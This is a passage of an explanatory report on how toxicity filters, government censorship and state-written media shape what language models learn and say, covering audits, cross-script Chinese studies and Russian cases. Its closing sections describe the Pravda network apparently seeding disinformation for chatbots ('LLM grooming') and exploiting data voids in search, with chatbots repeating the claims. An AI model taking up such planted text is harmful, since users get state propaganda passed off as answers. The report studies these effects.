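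Rates of this kind can mislead readers about which group loses more text. Suppose the filters flag 20 out of 1,000 sentences about one group, 15 of them for sexual words, and 40 out of 1,000 about another, 20 of them for sexual words. The word list then accounts for 75 per cent of the flagged sentences about the first group and 50 per cent of those about the second, even though it removed more sentences about the second.

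Stranisci and colleagues don't explain the figures on Central Americans, but the likeliest source is pornography or escort advertising that labels women by nationality. A word list flags only text that contains a listed term, so nearly all of these sentences must have contained one, most likely a sexual term. The slur list and the two classifiers flagged few of them. Mentions of Eastern Asians show a milder version of the same pattern. A few sites with repetitive text could account for much of it, since the audit included regions with as few as 50 sentences. If this explanation is right, the filter was probably right about most of these pages, and the figure is weak evidence of how much ordinary writing on Central America it removes.

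Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of what the filters had flagged and 91.3 per cent of what the guardrails had flagged. The sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters would probably do better on flagged text in general. The students made the same decision on 85 per cent of sentences, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance.

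Their reasons show how hard it would be to write a better rule. They marked an advertisement for "camgirls" for removal because it treated sex workers as objects, but marked one for "call girls" in Hyderabad to stay because sex workers might feel unrepresented without it.

### From the filter to the model

Filtering makes models less likely to produce toxic text. Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, with and without the Perspective filter. Without a prompt, the unfiltered model produced at least one toxic passage in 16 per cent of batches of 25, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained with the strictest filter. With harmless prompts, the rates were 44 and 17 per cent. Perspective also scored the passages, which could exaggerate the filter's effect, but human raters too found the filtered models less toxic.

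The evidence on whether filters improve quality is mixed. DataComp reports its best results, including on a standard test of image recognition, from methods that used the CLIP filter. Deas and colleagues note that most work on text filters also judges quality by benchmark scores. Those benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could remove nearly all of it from the training data without lowering the score. Strict toxicity filtering does measurably worsen performance. Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

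That experiment is also the most direct test of how a filter's exclusions affect a model. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised both losses, but more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

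The unfiltered model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American Language, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77 for tweets in white-aligned English. On average, it assigned the actual next token about half the probability that it did in white-aligned tweets (e^−0.76 ≈ 0.47). Filtering widened the gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found the same pattern, and found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations when the prompt was in African American Language.

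These models are small and old, and Welbl and colleagues' models had no post-training. But current models still have a dialect gap. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and several open models the same reasoning problems in African American Language and in standard American English, and every model family did worse in African American Language. Yang also split the text into single characters to test whether the way models divide words into tokens caused the gap, but this didn't consistently shrink it in the open models tested. Yang did not test filters, and the gap could equally come from how little African American Language there was to crawl.

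To settle the matter, researchers would have to train two models on the same crawl, one with the filter and one without, give both the same post-training, and compare how well they serve the people whose writing the filter removes. Welbl and colleagues did the first half of this in 2021. DataComp's developers later trained versions of CLIP on filtered collections but judged them by benchmark scores, not by how well they served particular groups. The later audits described here measured what filters remove or score lower, without training a model on what was left.

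Developers can also detect toxic text without deleting it. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's team did this with the corpus for Llama 3 and used the information at a later stage. This keeps a group's writing in the corpus, but if the classifier mistakes the group's ordinary speech for abuse, the model may still learn that mistake from the labels.

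## Text that censors have removed

Researchers can measure the effect of a developer's filter by comparing the text before and after filtering. They can rarely do this for government censorship, because nobody has a copy of what the web would have contained without it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) defines "censorship bias" as the slant a model acquires from the text that remains after censorship, which includes deletion, alteration and self-censorship.

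Censors can also block text before it is published. Baidu Baike, China's largest online encyclopaedia, reviews every edit before publishing it. When Yang and Roberts tried to create entries on the "June Fourth Movement" of 1989 and the activist Wu'erkaixi for *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the site returned an error. Blocking a site also reduces what people write there. Yang and Roberts cite evidence that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, even Chinese-language contributors outside the block wrote less because they had lost much of their audience.

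Censors' changes are easiest to measure in Russian, where the original text is still online. In 2023 a former director of Wikimedia Russia launched Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its editors change to comply with Russian law. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.9 million articles on the two sites. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75 per cent of them, and another 0.92 per cent were unavailable. But the changed articles drew 14.2 per cent of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and the editors had changed 77.5 per cent of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine. They described occupied Ukrainian towns as part of Russia and removed words such as "invasion" and "war". Ruwiki's founder has announced plans to train language models on it.

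Self-censorship leaves even less evidence, because no official edits or removes the text. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (Wang and Mayer, 2022) studied 7 million tweets from Hong Kong users. After Hong Kong's national security law took effect, these users were more than twice as likely as a control group to delete old posts. They also wrote less about subjects that mainland China censors on social media.

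### Why the gap is hard to see

A model has no record of text that was never in its corpus. Its probabilities for the next word always add up to one, so when a censor removes some continuations from the corpus, the remaining ones become more probable.

Suppose 1,000 texts describe what soldiers did in a square one night. In 600 of them the soldiers fired, and in 400 they cleared the square peacefully. A model trained on all of them would give "fired" a probability of 0.6. If a censor deletes 590 of the 600, a model trained on the remaining 410 texts would be more confident despite having less evidence, giving the peaceful version a probability of about 0.98 (400 out of 410).

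Loss, the developer's usual measure of progress, doesn't reveal the censorship either. Censorship lowers the minimum loss a model can reach on that word from 0.67 to 0.11, which makes the censored corpus look better. The loss falls because text that nearly always agrees is easier to predict.

Current models also learn from text that a national censor can't reach, including English text, so their training data usually contains the facts that the censor removed. A model may still not use those facts when someone asks in the censored language.

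### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

Yang and Roberts were the first to measure the effect of censored text on language software. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers (300 here) and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. Other researchers had used the same algorithm to make one set of embeddings from Baidu Baike and another from Chinese Wikipedia.

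To find out how favourably each set treats a word *t*, Yang and Roberts calculated

*s*(*t*) = mean cos(*t*, positive words) − mean cos(*t*, negative words),

where the cosine is higher the more alike two words' lists are. They did this for groups of words on ten subjects, and with two lists of positive and negative words. One list came from the Communist Party's usual themes, with words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline. The other was a general dictionary of good and bad words. The table gives the difference between the encyclopaedias in standard deviations. A minus sign means that Baidu Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia.

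| Subject | Stability or chaos | Good or bad |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Protests and petitions | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

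Most of the differences smaller than 0.3 could be due to chance. Nearly all the larger ones are in the direction the Party would want, and embeddings made from its newspaper, the *People's Daily*, differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way.

The exception is the people the Party denounces, who score worse on one list and better on the other. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contains too little about them for a model to form clear associations with their names, good or bad. Deletion seems to have removed much of the text about them. Wikipedia had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people, though Baidu Baike is 16 times its size.

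Yang and Roberts then trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same 5,000 hand-labelled examples each time and changing only the embeddings. The best type of program was right about 83 per cent of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 82 per cent with Wikipedia's, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem.

The programs made different mistakes depending on whether they used embeddings from Baidu Baike or Wikipedia. Those using Baidu Baike's tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy, while human readers called it positive. With Wikipedia's embeddings, the same type of program made the opposite mistake, giving a positive label to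 a headline that blamed freedom for "cancel culture", and the readers disagreed. The programs showed no clear difference on headlines about surveillance, social control or the Party itself.

Yang and Roberts say they can't separate censorship from the other differences between Baidu Baike and Wikipedia. For example, people who choose to write for Baidu Baike may hold different views from Wikipedia's editors, and some of that difference would exist without a censor.

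### The same question in two scripts

Ahmed and colleagues looked for the effect in modern assistants. Chinese can be written in Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, or Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A sentence can have the same words and grammar in both, so a researcher can change the script without changing the question.

Ahmed and colleagues asked seven models to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects that China censors or treats as sensitive, including 500 political prisoners, and 491 random nouns for comparison. They asked each question ten times in each script between November 2024 and January 2025. They used only American models because they wanted to study bias that nobody had built in deliberately, and Chinese-made models often refuse political questions outright, as *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* documents.

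Some of the answers differed depending on the script. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese characters, ChatGPT described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues compared the two sets of answers in four ways:

- **Refusals.** They counted a significant difference in either direction as evidence of bias.
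- **Opinion.** A program scored how positive and how negative each answer was, and they added the two scores together. More neutral answers in Simplified counted as evidence.
- **Detector.** They trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, then checked whether it labelled more of the Simplified answers as censored.
- **Embeddings.** They made embeddings from the answers and measured how close each subject was to opinionated adjectives. Weaker links in Simplified counted as evidence.

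The table shows their results for questions in Chinese. The refusals column gives the script in which the model refused more. An asterisk means the same test also found a significant difference for the random nouns.

| Model | More refusals in | Opinion | Detector | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Simplified | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o mini | Traditional | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Traditional | Yes* | Yes | No |
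| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Simplified | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.2 | No difference | No | Yes* | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Traditional | Yes | No | Yes* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Traditional* | No | No | Yes* |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model showed censorship bias, since each has at least one positive result, but their table supports a weaker claim. Of the 17 positive results, six also appeared for nouns that no censor would care about. In another three, the model refused more in Traditional Chinese, which is hard to explain by censorship of Simplified text. That leaves eight out of 28 comparisons, three of them for GPT-4o and none for Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even eight may be too high, because there were fewer than half as many nouns as sensitive subjects, so the tests were less likely to detect a difference among the nouns.

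The detector told the two encyclopaedias apart 99.98 per cent of the time, which suggests that they differ in obvious ways, such as layout or stock phrases, that it could use instead of signs of censorship. It also distinguished Chinese state media articles from those in the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91 per cent accuracy. But it labelled many of the Claude models' answers in Traditional Chinese as censored and almost none of those in Simplified Chinese, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

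A simpler comparison fits the theory better. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more positive about pro-government subjects in Simplified Chinese and more positive about dissidents in Traditional Chinese.

Ahmed and colleagues also asked the questions in English and told the models to answer in one of the two scripts. The number of refusals halved. The detector no longer found the expected difference for Llama or either Gemini model, but it now found one for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 28 comparisons, 15 were positive, down from 17. The researchers infer that English reduces the bias without removing it. However, the random nouns now differed in 13 comparisons, up from eight, so the sensitive subjects hardly stood out. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a Chinese speaker both asks the question and reads the answer in English.

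### What Traditional Chinese stands for

The design treats Traditional Chinese as the uncensored version of Simplified Chinese. But Taiwan has its own government, parties and national story, so its newspapers would disagree with mainland ones about Taiwan even if China had no censors. The random nouns can't rule out these political differences as an explanation, because people on both sides write about such words in much the same way. Traditional Chinese text is also missing some material, because writers in Hong Kong have been deleting their own posts.

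Models also treat Simplified and Traditional Chinese differently for reasons unrelated to politics. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, asked 11 models to name everyday things from their definitions. Most did better in Simplified. Given the definition of a pineapple, Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 answered correctly in Simplified but answered "papaya" in Traditional. But when asked to choose whom to hire from a list of names, most models favoured Taiwanese ones. Lyu and colleagues attribute these gaps to the amount of text in each script, preferences for particular characters and the way models split characters into tokens.

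*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested models on pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status, with similar pairs about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea as a control. Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified Chinese, 0.06 in Traditional Chinese and 0.03 in English. On a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taipei's), it scored 0.05 in Simplified and 0.58 in Traditional. For the other three countries, the gap between Simplified and Traditional was 0.02, so the difference on Taiwan wasn't simply due to the model being worse at Simplified Chinese.

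Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature and treats Taiwan's constitution as the standard for a correct answer, so a score of +1 isn't neutral either. Bolt's score in Simplified Chinese rose to 0.24 when Ko changed the wording to call the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and name the People's Republic in full.

Bolt's answers about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown fit less well with the idea that deletion causes the gap between the scripts. Few subjects are censored more heavily in China, yet the gap was only 0.13, a quarter of the gap on Taiwan. This result rests on only three pairs of statements. One possible explanation is that mainland sites publish so little about 1989 that much of the Simplified text on it comes from abroad, whereas they publish a great deal about Taiwan. Ko searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found Beijing's preferred terms in 14.5 per cent of the Simplified ones that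 mention Taiwan, compared with 3.9 per cent of the Traditional ones. The difference between the scripts may therefore come more from what mainland writers and state media publish than from what censors delete.

Models from more than one company have produced more Chinese propaganda in Simplified characters than in Traditional. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) labelled 4.83 per cent of answers by OpenAI's o3-mini-high as Chinese propaganda in Simplified and 1.58 per cent in Traditional. The rates for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were higher, at 6.83 and 2.42 per cent, but both models' rates were about three times as high in Simplified. But Ko's earlier *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which used only Traditional characters for its Chinese questions, still found that Western models kept less closely to Taiwan's position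 in Chinese than in English.

### Russian and other languages

There is less evidence for languages other than Chinese. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash judge 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Scores could range from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). The models' answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, averaging −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish and −45 in Russian.

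Russian's score was far from the least pro-Ukrainian, which makes censorship of the Russian web a weaker explanation for this result. Mandarin scored −43, and Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, had the least pro-Ukrainian score, −27. Models have probably seen very little Sango and may just agree less firmly with any statement in it, which would pull the score towards zero. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda could have shaped the training text but did not trace any of it.

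Russian-made assistants are a poor guide to the effect of missing text. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refuse very often in Russian, but their developers' rules could be the cause.

At least one developer has tried to correct for Russian censorship. Bergmanis and colleagues, who built the European model TildeOpen, reasoned that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where laws suppress opposing views. They blocked sanctioned and disinformation sites in all languages, then filtered the remaining Russian text by topic. Filtering can remove state-approved accounts of the war without restoring what Russian writers deleted or decided not to publish.

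## Text that states write or direct

Governments also add text to the web by writing it themselves and telling newspapers what to print. Researchers can measure this more easily than deletion, because anyone with copies of the official text can search a corpus for it.

In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central offices send out scripts, and both party and commercial newspapers print them as news. Waight and colleagues call news that the state scripts or selects "state-coordinated media", whoever publishes it. In their *Nature* paper, they trace such text from newspapers into training data and then look for its effects on models' answers. Five of the paper's six studies are on China.

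### Official wording in Chinese web text

Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for two collections of official text. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had traced to government scripts. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

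They broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 on how far they shared these runs. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86 and 95 per cent of them, respectively, involved copying.

By this test, 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, contained official wording. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that mentioned national leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. These higher rates are a better guide to what models learn about Chinese politics, because a model learns about the Party's Central Committee, for example, mainly from text that mentions it.

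Most of the matched pages share only some passages with an official article, and many mix unrelated items, so the official share of the *words* must be lower than 1.64 per cent. But the two collections hold only part of what the Chinese state writes, so the search can't find the rest.

Waight and colleagues also say that matched documents are 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it compares official wording on any site with pages from one site. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they found it in 0.13 per cent of documents, so official wording was about 12 times as common.

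Only 12.2 per cent of the matched documents came from a known Chinese government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of these known sites would leave most of the official wording in the corpus. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think more of the matches come from stock official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from crawls of the newspapers themselves.

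### Phrases that models know by heart

AI companies keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of official text in the output of commercial models. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the original text, allowing for small differences.

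Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the official phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary ones. In a sample of 9.5 million documents, 44 per cent of the ordinary openings had only one possible continuation, compared with 6 per cent of the official ones, which suggests that the official phrases were not simply easier to guess. The models' training data very probably included the official phrases. This doesn't show how much official text the data contained, or whether it affected the opinions the models express.

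The team has since repeated the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the paper's companion site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. The new scoring also counts the right ending anywhere in the output, so a longer output has more chances to contain it.

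### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether official text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues needed a model that had hardly seen any. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. They did this three times, each time starting afresh with a different corpus:

- news articles that the government had scripted
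- other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random web documents from CulturaX, after removing any that resembled official text.

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples and gave each copy the same short instruction training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 that had received only the instruction training. If the extra pretraining had no effect, the copy's answer would be judged more favourable half the time.

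After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model won almost 80 per cent. The other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web documents both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called China's system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called it a democracy.

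This is the best evidence in the paper that official text itself has an effect. The scripted and unscripted articles were both in Chinese, covered similar subjects and came from newspapers under state control, so the language can't explain the gap between them. The matching was rough, though, and the scripted articles may have covered more flattering events within a topic.

The 80 per cent figure is the share of answers that became more favourable, and it counts a slightly warmer answer the same as a complete reversal. The design probably exaggerates the effect, because models tend to retain best what they were trained on last, and this one was trained on the official text after everything else. It had also learned little from other Chinese text that might have counteracted the scripts. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training,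 and offer it as a demonstration of a plausible mechanism.

The same conclusion held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Translating the instruction training data into Chinese reduced the effect, which is some evidence that post-training in the right language can weaken a slant.

The scripted news was in Simplified Chinese, but it also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which is also how they rank by the number of tokens they share with Simplified Chinese. If official text shifts a model's answers in both Chinese scripts, studies that treat Traditional Chinese as free of mainland influence will underestimate that text's effect when they compare the two.

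### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese official text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated one answer of each pair, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was originally in Chinese. The assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time on other questions, which is close to chance.

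With an AI model as the judge, the figure for questions about China rose from 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 84.0 for GPT-4o, and from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 for the larger Claude Opus, so the gap was wider in each company's stronger model. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, which would not happen if they were only flattering the country whose language they were using.

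For the fifth study, Waight and colleagues took 822 real questions from logs of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. The team also found that when Chinese-language users raised politics with ChatGPT, half of their requests were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or something for work, and 30 per cent were for information or an opinion.

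These comparisons don't show what causes the gap. People who write in Chinese may view China's government more favourably than people who write in English, in which case their ordinary posts would produce a gap even if the state published nothing. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this explanation, and their pretraining experiment partly supports it, since web documents without official wording also made Llama's answers more favourable. But those documents came from an internet where censors had already removed criticism, so they are a biased sample of Chinese speakers' opinions. Ordinary opinion also can't easily explain why scripted news had a larger effect than the web documents. No one knows how much each cause contributes to the gap in a commercial model.

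### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds outside China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Denmark. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and had an AI judge pick the more favourable answer.

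The less free a country's press, as ranked by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, the more the models' answers favoured its government in the national language compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, answers were about equally favourable in both languages or slightly less favourable in the national one. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the test with newer models, where the correlation with press freedom was −0.89 across 38 countries. Every newer model also still described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

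The repeat leaves out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. According to the companion site's *Cross-National Audit*, this removed 2.5 per cent of the questions put to GPT-5.5 and 33.6 per cent of those put to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek refuses the most sensitive questions, its score is based on its answers to milder ones.

A correlation between countries has many possible causes, including what foreigners write. English text about Turkmenistan's government probably comes mostly from critics abroad, whereas English text about Denmark's is unlikely to be so hostile. A model's answers in Turkmen could then seem favourable by comparison even if the Turkmen text it was trained on were neutral. Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English and found much the same pattern, except for Claude Sonnet with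 Chinese. This makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to English, but Spanish and Chinese writers are also foreigners to these countries, so their text could have the same effect.

The comparison also cannot separate the effect of text a state supplies from the effect of text it removes, since a state that controls the press usually does both. Waight and colleagues say that each of their six studies could be explained in other ways on its own, but that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems like a fair argument that an effect exists. Only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of text the state wrote, and it did so in a small model under unusual conditions.

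### State media in other languages

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. The institution need not be a government. They found signs of the same mechanism in models' answers about vaccination schedules, which health authorities publish.

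Li and colleagues used their dataset of 118 million state media articles to measure how much of each language's web text comes from state outlets. They took the outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of news outlets, and sorted them into "controlled" and "independent". The last column of this table is the product of the other two.

| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of these | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
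|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

State media supply only 1.0 per cent of Russian pages and 0.2 per cent of Chinese ones, because those languages have so much other text. A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, since all the state media text in Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, comes from independent public broadcasters.

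The controlling government may also be foreign. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the US Agency for Global Media from independent to controlled. The agency oversees Voice of America, Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which have long published in languages such as Uyghur and Belarusian. Some of the controlled pages in those two languages may therefore be American and hostile to the governments in Beijing and Minsk.

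Li and colleagues' 0.2 per cent for Chinese is the share of pages from state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues' 1.64 per cent is the share of documents containing official wording, on any website. Only 12.2 per cent of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news sites, which also comes to 0.2 per cent of all documents (0.122 × 1.64). The close agreement is partly luck, because the corpora differ, Li and colleagues counted every page on a state outlet's site, including sport, and the 12.2 per cent includes government offices and commercial news. But most official wording in Chinese is evidently on sites that no list of state media would include. If the same is true of Khmer or Serbian, the table understates how far those governments' wording has spread.

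### From 39 to 93 per cent

In the dataset, controlled outlets' share of the state media pages in English web crawls rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent by 2025.

Most of the change came in two jumps. The first was in 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The second began in late 2024, as the number of independent pages fell, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers' opt-outs.

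These percentages are shares of state media, not of all English text. State media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent over the same years. Controlled outlets therefore rose modestly, from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of English pages, while independent ones fell from 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Controlled outlets' share was probably about twice as high in early 2017, when state media reached 0.6 per cent of pages. English crawls have thus lost nearly all of their public broadcasting, but they are not filling up with government propaganda. Only a count of private news sites would show how much independent reporting remains.

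The reclassification of the American agency inflates the figures somewhat, because Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. The United States has more pages in the English data than any other country, and 58.3 per cent of those pages count as controlled under the 2025 labels, compared with none under the 2024 labels. Most of the increase remains under the 2022 labels, with the controlled share rising from 33 to 82 per cent. The category is also broad enough to include both Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and Russia's RT.

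Li and colleagues compared state-controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine and found 215,984 English articles from the Russian outlets and 4,066 from the Ukrainian ones. The numbers were much closer in the countries' own languages, at 31,000 and 17,951. On most subjects related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied between 95 and 99 per cent of the English statements. They wrote that the peninsula had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. The comparison leaves out private English-language newspapers, which also write about Crimea.

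### Search results at the time of the question

State media can also reach an assistant's answers through web search instead of training, which is apparently how Mistral's Vibe came to cite Xinhua. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that assistants tend to cite sources their users can open, so they often send people to free state media instead of paywalled Western newspapers.

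Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about who owns disputed territories. They asked about Crimea, for example, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. The models answered without outside sources, using Wikipedia, or using state media from the countries involved.

When a model was asked a question in a country's language and could search only that country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language state media, which governments aim at foreigners, had a stronger effect than articles in the country's own language. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the English articles are more one-sided, because models trust English text more, or both. Giving a model articles from all the claimants at once made its answers more consistent across languages.

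State media also made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests, and more in 2. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of accuracy. That is reasonable for questions about who controls a territory, but less so for questions about who ought to control it. Using Wikipedia as the standard also gives it an advantage over other sources, because any answer it supports counts as correct.

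The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old. A real search engine would also normally return a mix of state and private sources. The test that restricted a model to one country's outlets is closest to searching in a language like Uyghur, where a search may find few other sources.

### Text planted for chatbots

The effects described above could occur without any government intending to influence AI, and most of the Chinese scripts predate ChatGPT. But researchers suspect that a Russian operation, the Pravda network, does target AI. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network consists of about 150 websites that only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation,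 warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming".

The following month, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In an informal check described in a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had identified and linked to fact-checkers.

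The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard asked about stories it already knew the network had spread, and 13 prompts are too few to give a reliable rate for Russian disinformation in general. Chatbots also change from month to month.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the few references they found to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. In their view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site because its search found nothing better. This doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, since somebody still had to put the page there. Anyone who wanted to plant a story would do best to choose a subject that no reputable newspaper had covered. The evidence does count against the idea that the network can change what chatbots say about well-reported events.

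Even NewsGuard's higher figure doesn't show that the network caused the answers. The network only republishes stories, so a chatbot could have picked up the same story from the Russian outlet that first ran it, or from someone arguing about it on social media. The network's sites may matter more when a chatbot cites them by name.

The dispute is also mostly about search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard as saying that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data". Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues examined a training corpus in their tests. Republished articles may have little effect in pretraining, because developers try to remove duplicates, but translations are harder to detect, and the network publishes in many languages. To test whether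 the network affects pretraining, someone could count its pages in an open corpus such as FineWeb and then train one model with them and another without.

### Taking Russian state media out

Bergmanis and colleagues did not wait for such a test before applying two filters to the corpus of their European model TildeOpen, one for websites and one for topics in Russian text. They cite the Pravda network as one of their reasons.

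The website filter excluded the Pravda network, Russian outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. Bergmanis and colleagues describe these exclusions as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice.

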